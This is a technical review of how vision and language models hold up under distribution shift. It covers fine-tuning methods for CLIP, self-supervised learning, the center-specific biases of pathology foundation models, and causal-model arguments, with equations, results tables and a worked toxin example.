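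Goyal and colleagues could not attribute FLYP's advantage to any single ingredient. Using the same sentences with a classification loss worked less well, as did freezing the text network. Accuracy on a tumor-detection task fell by 1.3 points when they corrected an apparent flaw in the contrastive loss, which pushes an image away from the captions of other images of the same class in the batch. They suggest that matching the pre-training procedure itself matters, but this mostly restates the result.

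### Which findings still hold?

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with newer ones on the same medium-sized CLIP. The paper's own method, SAE-FT, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks CLIP's image vector into recognizable features such as "ladder". During fine-tuning, SAE-FT penalizes features that the original model did not use for the image. A simpler alternative adds the penalty $\lambda\lVert r-r_0\rVert^2$, where $r$ is the image's current vector and $r_0$ is its vector in the original model.

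| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifts | Wildlife, new cameras (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts only | 68.3% | 59.5% | 11.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 35.6 |
| FLYP, without averaging | 82.6% | 60.6% | 36.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 30.8 to 33.1, depending on $\alpha$ |
| Simple penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 34.7 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 38.1 |

Weight averaging and a one-line penalty still do equally well on the ImageNet shifts. FLYP's advantage is less certain. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which used a smaller CLIP model, FLYP averaged 55.3% under shift, compared with 56.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 58.1% for WiSE-FT.

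Averaging reduced performance on the wildlife dataset, probably because the zero-shot model had so little to contribute. Wortsman and colleagues had earlier reported a gain of 6.2 points on this dataset with a larger CLIP. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) supports the newer result, finding that averaging helped on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, but not on the wildlife dataset.

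The autoencoder also shows how many of the original features survive fine-tuning. Only 19% survived full fine-tuning, compared with 43% for WiSE-FT and 78% for SAE-FT. Yet WiSE-FT and SAE-FT had almost the same accuracy under the ImageNet shifts, so the number of surviving features predicts robustness poorly.

Engineers now often adapt large models with low-rank adapters (LoRA). These freeze each weight matrix $W$ and add a small learned correction, giving $W+\gamma AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% as many as the original matrix. According to the review *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), LoRA preserves performance outside the target task better than full fine-tuning but learns the target task less well.

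Preserving more of a pre-trained model does not guarantee better accuracy under shift. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) fine-tuned language models to recognize unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning scored higher than LoRA in all four comparisons on one unfamiliar dataset and in three of four on another, though most differences were within the variation between runs. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) points out that comparisons can also mislead if the two methods use different learning rates, since large steps alone can move a model far from its starting point.

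The older advice transfers poorly to at least one model that answers questions about pictures. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter model, on one question-answering dataset and tested it on nine others. All the fine-tuning methods used LoRA.

| Method | Reference accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.4% | 37.2% |
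| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3% | 62.6% |
| Linear probing | 78.2% | 55.0% |
| LP-FT | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| WiSE-FT | 71.4% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on every shifted dataset. The methods designed to protect robustness did worse, except for SPD, which pulls selected layers back towards their original weights and did slightly better, at 63.6% under shift. Huang and colleagues point out that PaliGemma is fine-tuned with the same objective as in pre-training, as in FLYP, and that WiSE-FT helps only if the original model has robustness worth recovering. The original model may also have lost points simply because it did not know the expected answer format.

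For language models, the debate has centered on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning memorized its training data and did worse out of distribution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trace much of this difference to the data. Supervised fine-tuning generalized equally well when they trained on as many sample answers as reinforcement learning generated, and it did better when they also improved the mixture of sources. How narrow the fine-tuning data is may therefore matter more than the choice of method.

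### Biases in the fine-tuning data

Methods that keep a model close to its starting point can preserve only the robustness it started with. In the example of the blurry cats and dogs, suppose the zero-shot model uses only the outline, with a weight of 1.73, and fine-tuning adds a weight of 2.20 on the setting. Averaging with $\alpha=0.5$ reduces the setting's weight to 1.10, below the outline's 1.73, so the classifier follows the outline again. But if the zero-shot model had already learned the same weight on the setting from web pictures, averaging would leave that weight at 2.20.

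Even in the favorable case, engineers who relied on reference data would choose the wrong mixture. For any $\alpha$ above about 0.79, the classifier follows the setting and scores 90% on reference data, compared with 85% below that value. LP-FT doesn't avoid the problem, because its probe trains on the same biased pictures rather than on balanced groups as in Deep Feature Reweighting. The probe gives the setting a weight of 2.20 in the first step.

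A robot controller's success on the tasks it was adapted to can reveal little about its robustness to visual changes. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, after adapting them to one set of simulated tasks. When the camera view, sensor noise or other visual conditions changed, the success rates of two existing models fell by 37.6 and 52.3 percentage points, while that of a new method designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts fell by 12.5. A control version of the new method did about as well as the full method on the original tasks (82.0% against 81.6% success) but much worse under the visual changes (38.2% against 69.1%).

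## Is self-supervised learning more robust than supervised learning?

Self-supervised learning (SSL) trains a network without labels, so training doesn't favor a feature merely because it matches a biased label. But before an SSL network can classify images, someone has to train a classifier on its features, usually with labels.

### Three ways to train without labels

*Contrastive learning* resembles CLIP's training, with a second picture in place of the caption. The program makes two altered versions, or views, of each picture in a batch, usually by random cropping and color changes. An encoder network turns the two views of picture $i$ into vectors $z_i$ and $z_i'$. For a batch of $K$ pictures, the loss is

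$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j')/\tau}}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. As with CLIP's captions, the encoder has to match each view to its partner among the whole batch. Without the other pictures, the encoder could give every input the same vector and so reach perfect agreement, a failure known as collapse. SimCLR and MoCo are two widely used contrastive methods.

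*Self-distillation* needs no comparison with other pictures. In DINO, a student network sees one view and a teacher network sees another. Each turns its view into probabilities over a set of categories that have no meaning in advance, and the student minimizes

$$-\sum_k p_{\text{teacher}}(k)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(k)$$

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, $\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-m)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$ with $m$ just below 1, and are not trained on this loss. DINO also adjusts the teacher's output to prevent collapse. BYOL, a related method, also uses a slowly updated teacher but compares vectors instead of probabilities.

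*Masked prediction* hides part of the input and trains a network to fill it in. A masked autoencoder (MAE) cuts an image into patches, encodes the visible ones with a network $E$, and reconstructs the rest with a second network $D$, minimizing $\lVert D(E(x_{\text{visible}}))-x_{\text{hidden}}\rVert^2$. BERT similarly learned from text by predicting missing words.

All three methods learn about $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, rather than $P(Y\mid X)$. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) explain why this might help in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* When two features predict the label equally well, supervised training doesn't encourage a network to learn both. An SSL task rewards features that describe the input, so for an image of a cat on a sofa, it encourages the network to learn the sofa as well as the cat's coat and pose. But the representation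 will also include the spurious feature, and a classifier trained on biased labels can still rely on it.

### What augmentation teaches a network to keep

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, work out which information contrastive learning should keep. They divide the hidden factors behind a picture into *content* $c$, which augmentation never changes, and *style* $s$, which it can change. A fixed process $f$ turns both into pixels, so the original picture is $x=f(c,s)$ and its altered version is $\tilde x=f(c,\tilde s)$. The encoder $g$ minimizes

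$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2\big]-H(g(x))$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how widely the encoder's outputs spread. The contrastive loss approximates this objective when the batch is large. Any trace of style in the output makes the two versions differ and raises the first term. The entropy term rewards the encoder for keeping as much other information as it can. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the best encoder satisfies $g(x)=h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. Its features may mix the content variables together, but they lose none of the content and contain nothing else.

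The proof requires $f$ to be smooth and invertible, so that a picture fully determines its content and style. Essentially every combination of content and style must be possible. Augmentation must leave content unchanged, and each style variable must have some chance of changing to any nearby value. The encoder must have as many output dimensions as there are content variables, and the proof assumes unlimited data and a perfectly minimized loss. Unlike many earlier results, the theorem allows content to influence style, as when cows tend to stand on grass.

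"Content" here means whatever augmentation does not change, whether or not it matters for the task. Crops, flips and color changes don't change whether the animal is in a living room or on a lawn, so the setting counts as content in the cats-and-dogs example. A network that behaved exactly as the theorem describes would preserve the setting.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on rendered images of seven kinds of object, such as teapots and hares, with known positions, lighting and colors. They trained a contrastive network with various image augmentations. The table shows how well its features predicted the object's class (accuracy) and the background's hue ($R^2$).

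| How the two views differ | Object class | Background hue |
|---|---|---|
| Small random crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Large random crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Color distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and color distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Object and spotlight rendered in new positions | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With small crops alone, the features preserved the background's hue perfectly, but class accuracy was no better than chance among seven classes. According to the theorem, the network should keep both hue and class, and it did when the experimenters moved the object and spotlight before rendering the scene. Two crops of one picture share a background color, which is enough to match them, so the network apparently used that shortcut even though it never saw a label. Adding color distortion removed the shortcut, and the network then learned the object classes.

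### ReLIC's invariance penalty

Contrastive learning encourages invariance to augmentation only indirectly. In *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) introduce ReLIC, which adds an explicit penalty when augmentation changes the model's predictions. They assume that content and style are independent causes of an image and that only content affects the label. Under these assumptions, augmentation imitates an intervention on style, as in the work of Ilse and colleagues, so it should not change a prediction based on content.

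Let $p_a(j\mid x_i)$ be the probability the network assigns to picture $j$ as the match for picture $i$, when $a$ is the pair of alterations applied to them. ReLIC minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}+\alpha\sum_{a,a'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_a\,\Vert\,p_{a'}\big)$$

The contrastive loss mainly requires the correct match to have the highest probability, while the penalty also constrains the probabilities of the other candidates. Suppose a photo of a tabby cat resembles a photo of a lynx in color but not in gray. The contrastive loss can be low for both versions, but the penalty is high until the resemblance no longer depends on color. Mitrovic and colleagues prove that features that give invariant predictions when telling every picture apart also do so on any coarser task, such as telling cats from dogs.

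Each network is a ResNet-50 that was trained on ImageNet without labels, then frozen and given a linear classifier. The first column of results is mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, and the second is the error rate on ImageNet-R. Lower is better in both.

| Method | Corruptions (mCE) | Renditions (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.7 | 63.9% |
| SimCLR | 87.5 | 81.7% |
| ReLIC | 76.4 | 77.4% |
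| BYOL | 72.3 | 77.0% |
| ReLIC with a slow-moving teacher | 70.8 | 76.2% |

ReLIC beat SimCLR by 11 points on corruptions, but the version of ReLIC with a teacher beat BYOL by only 1.5, perhaps because BYOL's objective already closely resembles an invariance penalty. Augmentation may also explain part of the SSL networks' success on corruptions, since they trained on blurred and color-distorted pictures, which resemble some of the test corruptions, while the supervised network was trained in the ordinary way. On the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R, every SSL network did far worse than the supervised one.

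### Comparisons with supervised training

Self-supervision can also supplement labels. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on labeled CIFAR-10 pictures and also trained it to predict whether a picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Fur texture looks much the same upside down, so this second task should encourage a network to learn shape. Average accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 72.3% to 76.9%, while accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed, going from 94.7% to 95.5%. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points for Gaussian noise and fell only for JPEG compression, by a small amount. These results support adding self-supervision to supervised training, but the experiment didn't test self-supervision without labels.

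Shi and colleagues compared supervised training with methods that could replace it: three self-supervised learning (SSL) methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and autoencoders, which compress a picture and reconstruct it. One of their datasets pairs a handwritten digit with a photo of a car or a plane. In training, 0 always appears with a car and 1 with a plane, but in the test the pairing is random.

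Much as in Deep Feature Reweighting, Shi and colleagues froze each network and trained a new last layer on a small sample of shifted data, in which the digit no longer predicts the vehicle. Otherwise, a biased last layer could make the features look less informative than they are. They also report how much the new layer improved accuracy, and subtracting that gain gives the accuracy with an ordinary last layer. The table shows both accuracies. The SSL figures are averages over the three methods, and the satellite figures are for the worst region.

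| Task under shift | SSL, new last layer | Supervised, new last layer | SSL, ordinary last layer | Supervised, ordinary last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car or plane, after training where the digit always matched | 86.1% | 51.5% | 51.3% | 50.7% |
| Shape, after training where color always matched | 82.7% | 44.0% | 33.4% | 33.3% |
| Tumors at a new hospital | 89.8% | 86.8% | 81.0% | 79.4% |
| Tumors, after training where hospital always matched the label | 80.9% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 67.5% |
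| Satellite images from later years | 29.6% | 35.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |

In the two artificial tasks, SSL preserved the harder feature, which supervised training largely lost. With an ordinary last layer, though, both kinds of network did no better than guessing. Making use of the SSL network's advantage required unbiased labels.

Results on the real datasets are less clear. SSL did somewhat better than supervised learning on tumors, where results vary considerably between runs, and worse on satellite images. When Shi and colleagues also tied the satellite labels to their domains in training, supervised learning lost its lead (25.7% against 26.9% for SSL, with new last layers). SSL therefore seems most useful when the spurious correlation is extreme. Autoencoders did well on the cars and planes (79.9%) but poorly on satellite images (22.8%), probably because they use capacity to reconstruct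 fine detail.

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) tests robustness to altered images rather than to spurious features. Networks pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures were tested on images from five other datasets with distorted brightness, shuffled patches or shuffled pixels. Two supervised ResNet-50s lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy on average, while nine SSL versions lost between 32.8% and 36.5%. The advantage doesn't clearly extend to masked prediction. On one dataset, an MAE lost 27.2%, about as much as the worse of two supervised networks, while DINO lost 20.1%.

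The result reversed when the alterations affected the pre-training images. On CIFAR-10, supervised training lost 16.7%, while four SSL methods lost between 20.3% and 25.2%. On 100 ImageNet classes, supervised training lost 6.65% and MoCo lost 28.0%. Cropping seems to be responsible, because a random crop of a shuffled image no longer has the arrangement of the whole. When the experimenters cropped CIFAR-10 images before shuffling them, one of MoCo's losses fell from 27.9% to 11.0%, slightly less than the supervised network's 12.6%. SSL thus depends heavily on augmentation that suits the data.

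The comparison also depends on the test. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) varies properties such as an object's pose, size and position. With linear classifiers, supervised networks were slightly more robust on average, although the best result came from a self-supervised one. After full fine-tuning, the supervised networks were much more robust.

### Unlabeled data from the place of use

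A hospital that adopts a tumor detector has plenty of its own slides but few labels for them. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested whether such unlabeled data help. They added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets, in some cases from the same hospitals, years or countries as the test data. For pictures, they pre-trained with SwAV, which groups pictures into clusters and trains the network to assign two views of the same picture to the same cluster. For text, they continued training BERT to predict missing words. They then fine-tuned each network on the labeled data.

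| Task and measure | Source of unlabeled data | ERM | SSL, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors (accuracy) | Test hospital | 82.0 | 91.4 |
| Land use from satellites (worst region) | Test years | 34.8 | 36.3 |
| Wildlife (macro F1) | Other cameras | 32.2 | 29.0 |
| Wealth from satellites (correlation) | Test countries | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Toxic comments (worst group) | Other comments | 66.6 | 65.7 |
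| Product reviews (10th-percentile reviewer) | Test reviewers | 54.2 | 53.9 |

The only large gain was in identifying tumors, where the network had already seen unlabeled slides from the test hospital. That is a realistic way to use SSL, but it doesn't show that SSL helps with images from unfamiliar hospitals. In identifying wildlife, adding 819,120 unlabeled pictures from 3,215 other cameras didn't help. Training on those pictures with their true labels raised the score to 44.0, so they contained useful information that SSL failed to extract.

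Sagawa and colleagues suggest that BERT had less to gain because its original training text already resembled the comments and reviews. Both text datasets also test models on subgroups of familiar kinds of input, which fits the rule of thumb that pre-training helps little with in-support shifts.

### Large self-supervised vision models

SSL models have improved much since these comparisons. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that, with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, beats its predecessor DINOv2 by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. It is also the most robust of the models the paper compares on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch it roughly matches the strongest models trained on captioned images, and on ObjectNet it is close behind the best of them.

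Large SSL models can therefore match image-text models on these tests, which the small networks of 2020 could not do. But DINOv3 was trained on a huge collection of web images, so domain contamination may explain part of its success on renditions. To isolate the effect of removing labels, someone would have to train a supervised model of the same size on the same images.

### Spurious features without labels

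Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, trained SimSiam networks from scratch on datasets with known spurious features. They then trained a linear classifier on balanced data, which should have let SSL perform at its best. Worst-group accuracy was still only 48.3% on Waterbirds and 42.3% on MetaShift, though it reached 77.5% on CelebA. Starting from a network pre-trained on ImageNet would probably have raised these figures, but the experiment was meant to show what SSL learns from the biased images alone.

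They trace the problem to augmentation. For each pair of groups, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and measured its error on augmented pictures. On Waterbirds, the error averaged 25.3% for groups with the same background but different bird types, and 11.2% for groups with the same bird type but different backgrounds. So augmentation hid the bird more often than the background, as when a tight crop leaves little except water. Training two such views to agree teaches the network to recognize water. Hiding the bird also violates the assumption in the theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues that augmentation leaves content unchanged.

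Balancing the groups during SSL gave inconsistent results, from a loss of 19.4 points on a version of CIFAR-10 to a gain of 4.1 on CelebA. This makes sense if augmentation is the cause, because balancing the groups doesn't change what cropping removes. Hamidieh and colleagues got better results by setting some weights in the network's later layers to zero for one of the two views. The idea was that the network would forget rare examples first, so training would emphasize them more. Worst-group accuracy rose to 56.3% on Waterbirds and 79.6% on MetaShift, without group labels during pre-training.

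These findings limit how far the results on cars and planes generalize. The vehicle filled a fixed part of every picture and the SSL features described it well, but a bird can be small enough for a crop to miss. *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023) adds that when two attributes nearly always occur together, a network can minimize the SSL loss by learning the easier one and suppressing the other.

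Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, extend this argument to masked prediction. They treat each picture in a batch as its own class, with one version as the "label" and the other, a second view or a masked copy, as the input. If background or style differs between the pictures in a batch, it helps to match the two versions, and the network learns to use it. Their remedy is to build batches in which background and style carry no such information:

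1. Train a generative model to estimate the hidden variables $s$, such as background or style, that help produce each picture.
2. Calculate from $s$ how likely each possible match is. Statisticians call this a propensity score and use it to compare similar patients in medical studies.
3. Fill each batch with pictures whose scores are as close as possible, then apply any SSL method as usual.

A batch might then consist entirely of animals on grass, so the network has to tell them apart by something other than the grass. Qiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, perfectly matched batches give the lowest worst-case loss across environments. In their experiments, SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy rose from 70.5% to 73.7% and DINO's from 73.9% to 76.0%. These gains are useful, but the main experiments measure ordinary accuracy, transfer to other tasks and learning from few examples, not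 reliance on a known spurious feature. Harder batches could also improve features for other reasons.

### Hospitals in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and scanned. Expert labels are expensive and unlabeled slides are plentiful, so the field has widely adopted SSL. Several groups have trained large models, known as pathology foundation models, on slides from many hospitals. Other teams can train a small classifier on such a model's features to recognize, for example, a type of cancer. Each hospital's staining and other procedures leave a distinctive pattern in its images.

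de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models for this signature. All ten encoded it strongly. A slide's features predicted which medical center it came from more accurately than they predicted the tissue source or the type of cancer, and slides grouped together more by center than by biology. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarizes these results, the center was predictable with 93–99% accuracy for all but one model. In only one, Virchow2, did biological features outweigh the center's signature, and then only slightly.

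Features that reveal the hospital don't necessarily cause wrong diagnoses, since a classifier could ignore that information. De Jong and colleagues therefore examined cancer-type classifiers built on these features, and found that the errors were attributable to images of other cancer types from the same center. If a hospital contributes many slides of one lung cancer and few of another, a slide of the rarer cancer may lie closer to the hospital's other slides than to slides of the same cancer from elsewhere. The classifier then gives the wrong diagnosis. The pneumonia detector that recognized hospitals failed in the same way, but here the hospital's signature entered the features before anyone supplied a diagnosis.

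The theory of content and style suggests why. A stain or scanner affects a whole slide, so two crops from the same slide share its effects. Training a network to match the crops therefore rewards it for recognizing those effects, unless augmentation thoroughly obscures them. SwAV's good result on tumors is consistent with this. Telling tumor from normal tissue may be easier than telling cancers apart, and a network can detect tumors well while its features still identify the hospital.

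Larger training sets seem to help somewhat. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also reports a study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 pathology models, in which robustness correlated with the amount of training data ($\rho=0.692$). Robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Kömen and colleagues also tried standardizing the stain colors in the images and statistically removing differences between centers from the features. Even with both corrections, performance dropped from one center to another.

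## Why might these remedies be insufficient without causal structure?

All three remedies can leave a network relying on a feature that later stops being predictive, such as visual traits that reveal which hospital a tissue slide came from. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) credit augmentation, pre-training, self-supervision and suitable architectures with progress on robustness, but report an argument that "such fixes may not be sufficient". The argument is that a system must learn an underlying causal model as well as statistical associations to generalize well outside the training distribution.

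The 2021 paper takes the argument from a textbook, *Elements of Causal Inference* by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017). The book points out that machine learning has succeeded where the distribution stays the same between training and testing, and that a probability distribution alone gives no way to describe what might change. The book makes this point about distributions in general, and the 2021 paper applies it to the three remedies.

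The claim that data augmentation, pre-training and self-supervision may not be sufficient is true if they miss even one distribution shift that matters. The claim that robustness requires a causal model is much stronger, because it rules out every other way to achieve robustness.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) describes how each variable in a system gets its value:

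$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i,\,U_i),\qquad i=1,\dots,n$$

The parents of $X_i$, written $\mathrm{PA}_i$, are its direct causes, and the noise term $U_i$ stands for everything outside the model. The noise terms are independent of one another, and in the standard version no variable can affect itself through a loop. The sign $:=$ means that the right side determines the left side but not the reverse.

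Suppose $X_1$ is a patient's exposure to a toxin, $Y$ the severity of the resulting illness, and $X_2$ a laboratory reading that rises with severity. All have mean zero, and

$$Y:=X_1+U,\qquad X_2:=Y+V$$

where $X_1$ has variance 1, $U$ has variance 1 and $V$ has variance 0.25. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$.

In an SCM, an intervention replaces one or more assignments and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, while a soft one changes its function or noise. For example, a laboratory makes a soft intervention when it buys a machine with an inverted scale, so that $X_2:=-Y+V$. The altered model generates a new distribution, called an interventional distribution. An SCM therefore describes a family of distributions, one for each possible intervention, while an ordinary statistical model describes only one.

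Two structural causal models (SCMs) can generate the same data but predict different effects of interventions. Peters and colleagues give an example with two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with some trait. Gene A affects the trait, while a third gene affects both gene B and the trait. Deleting gene A therefore changes the trait but deleting gene B does not, and no amount of data from unaltered organisms could reveal this difference.

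### Independent mechanisms

Causal structure helps with distribution shift only if parts of it stay the same when others change. Peters and colleagues explain why one might expect this with the altitudes and average temperatures of cities. Higher cities are colder, and one can write the joint distribution in two ways:

$$P(A,T)=P(A)\,P(T\mid A)=P(T)\,P(A\mid T)$$

Raising a city would cool it, but heating it would not lower its altitude. Austrian and Swiss cities are at different altitudes, so the distribution of altitude, $P(A)$, differs between the countries. The same physics makes high places cold in both, so the distribution of temperature given altitude, $P(T\mid A)$, should be about the same. The second factorization, $P(T)P(A\mid T)$, has no such stable part.

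They generalize this into the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that a system consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about another. Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesize that small distribution shifts usually change only a few mechanisms.

In the toxin example, the causal factorization is $P(X_1)\,P(Y\mid X_1)\,P(X_2\mid Y)$, and the new machine changes only the last factor. An ordinary predictor estimates $P(Y\mid X_1,X_2)$. This distribution depends on both the mechanism of the illness and that of the machine, so it changes too.

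The principle is an assumption about the world, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that some systems violate it, for instance when design or evolution has tuned their parts to one another.

### Robustness as a worst case

Schölkopf and colleagues define a robust predictor as one whose error stays low under every intervention in some set. Let $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal G}$ be the set of distributions that those interventions can produce in a system with causal graph $\mathcal G$. The best predictor $g$ then solves

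$$\min_{g}\ \max_{P^{\dagger}\in\,\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^{\dagger}}\big[\ell(g(X),Y)\big]$$

Unlike ERM, this formula minimizes the error on the worst of many distributions.

They interpret all three remedies as approximations to this formula. Pre-training on diverse data is still ERM, but on a mixture of many distributions. It helps with other distributions in the set only if the mixture contains information about them. Augmentation creates artificial interventions, such as rotating a picture, and usually averages over a random sample of them instead of taking the maximum. Self-supervision has the loosest connection to the formula. It learns about $P(X)$, and the difficulty is finding training tasks that yield features informative about how the data arise.

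Engineers can train only on the environments they have. If these don't cover the whole set, the error in the missing environments can be arbitrarily large. Schölkopf and colleagues add that nobody can test in advance whether the data are diverse enough, because the test would need examples from those missing environments.

### The remedies in the toxin example

With a linear predictor $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, setting the derivatives of the expected squared error to zero gives

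$$w_1+w_2=1,\qquad w_1+2.25\,w_2=2$$

The solution is $w_1=0.2$ and $w_2=0.8$. The residual is $0.2U-0.8V$, with an expected square of $0.04+0.16=0.2$. A predictor that uses only $X_1$ leaves all of $U$ unexplained, so its error is 1. ERM therefore puts most of its weight on the laboratory reading.

With the inverted machine, the first predictor misses $Y$ by $1.6X_1+1.8U-0.8V$, and its error rises to $2.56+3.24+0.16=5.96$. Predicting the average severity for every patient would give an error of 2. The predictor that uses exposure alone still has an error of 1.

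The next table shows what ERM learns from other training data. "Randomized" means each example gets a value drawn at random from the variable's usual distribution, with the label unchanged.

| Training data | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Error, old machine | Error, inverted machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.96 |
| Half from the old machine, half from one with $X_2:=0.5Y+V$ | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 5.36 |
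| 90% old machine, 10% inverted | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 3.10 |
| Old machine, plus a copy of each example with $X_2$ randomized | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 1.72 |
| Half old machine, half inverted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ randomized in every example | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_1$ randomized in every example | 0 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 7.33 |

Diverse data can remove the reliance on the reading completely. With equal amounts of data from both machines, the positive and negative correlations cancel, and ERM learns the causal predictor without being given any causal information. But the data must vary in the right way. If the reading still rises with severity on the second machine, $w_2$ stays at 0.80, and a small share of inverted readings only reduces $w_2$.

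Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze the same chain of cause and effect in two training environments with different amounts of noise in exposure and illness. The weight on $X_2$ is 0.91 in one and 0.95 in the other, so it stays high when the two are pooled. They prove that minimizing the worst error over the two environments is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the errors, so that doesn't solve the problem either. With the old and inverted machines, that average weights the two equally, so the worst-case method would find the causal predictor there even if inverted readings were rare.

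Augmentation works perfectly when it randomizes $X_2$ and does harm when it randomizes $X_1$. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, prove a more general version of the favorable result. If the alterations produce every possible value of the spurious factors and change nothing else, then training the network to treat all versions of an example alike finds the best predictor that ignores those factors, whatever the causal structure. They call this the gold standard but point out that listing all the alterations is impossible in general because nobody knows all the spurious factors.

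Self-supervised learning on $(X_1,X_2)$ would find that the two have a covariance of 1, which doesn't reveal which of them causes $Y$. If all the variables are Gaussian, even labeled data from the old machine can't settle it. Consider a model in which the arrows run the other way:

$$Y:=\tfrac{8}{9}X_2+U',\qquad X_1:=\tfrac12Y+V'$$

If $X_2$ has variance 2.25, $U'$ has variance $2/9$ and $V'$ has variance $1/2$, this model produces the same joint distribution of all three variables as the original. But $X_2$ is now the cause, and the predictor that is robust to any change to $X_1$ is $\tfrac{8}{9}X_2$. The robust predictor therefore ignores $X_2$ under the original model and $X_1$ under this one, even though the data are the same.

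This ambiguity doesn't always arise. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), an essay that the 2021 paper expands, explains that when an effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise, a model of the same form usually doesn't fit in the reverse direction. Linear functions with Gaussian noise are an exception. A second environment can also help, since data from the inverted machine would show that the relation between exposure and illness had stayed the same while the reading's relation to each had changed.

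The direction of cause and effect also affects whether unlabeled data should help at all. If $X$ causes $Y$, the principle of independent mechanisms implies that $P(X)$ contains no information about $P(Y\mid X)$, but it may if $Y$ causes $X$. For example, Peters and colleagues describe a binary label that shifts a measurement up or down, so that unlabeled measurements form two peaks, one for each label. Image classification often resembles this case because the kind of animal determines what the picture looks like. Self-supervision can then learn from clusters that correspond to the labels, but the picture's setting also produces clusters.

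### When is the causal predictor best?

The argument is a theorem for a wide enough set of interventions. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) states that in a linear model the causal coefficients minimize the worst-case error over all interventions on variables other than $Y$. In the toxin example, if $w_2$ is not zero, an intervention that sets $X_2$ to a million makes the error enormous, and if $w_1$ is not 1, a large enough change in exposure does the same. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) proves that the causal mechanism is the unique solution for nonlinear models too.

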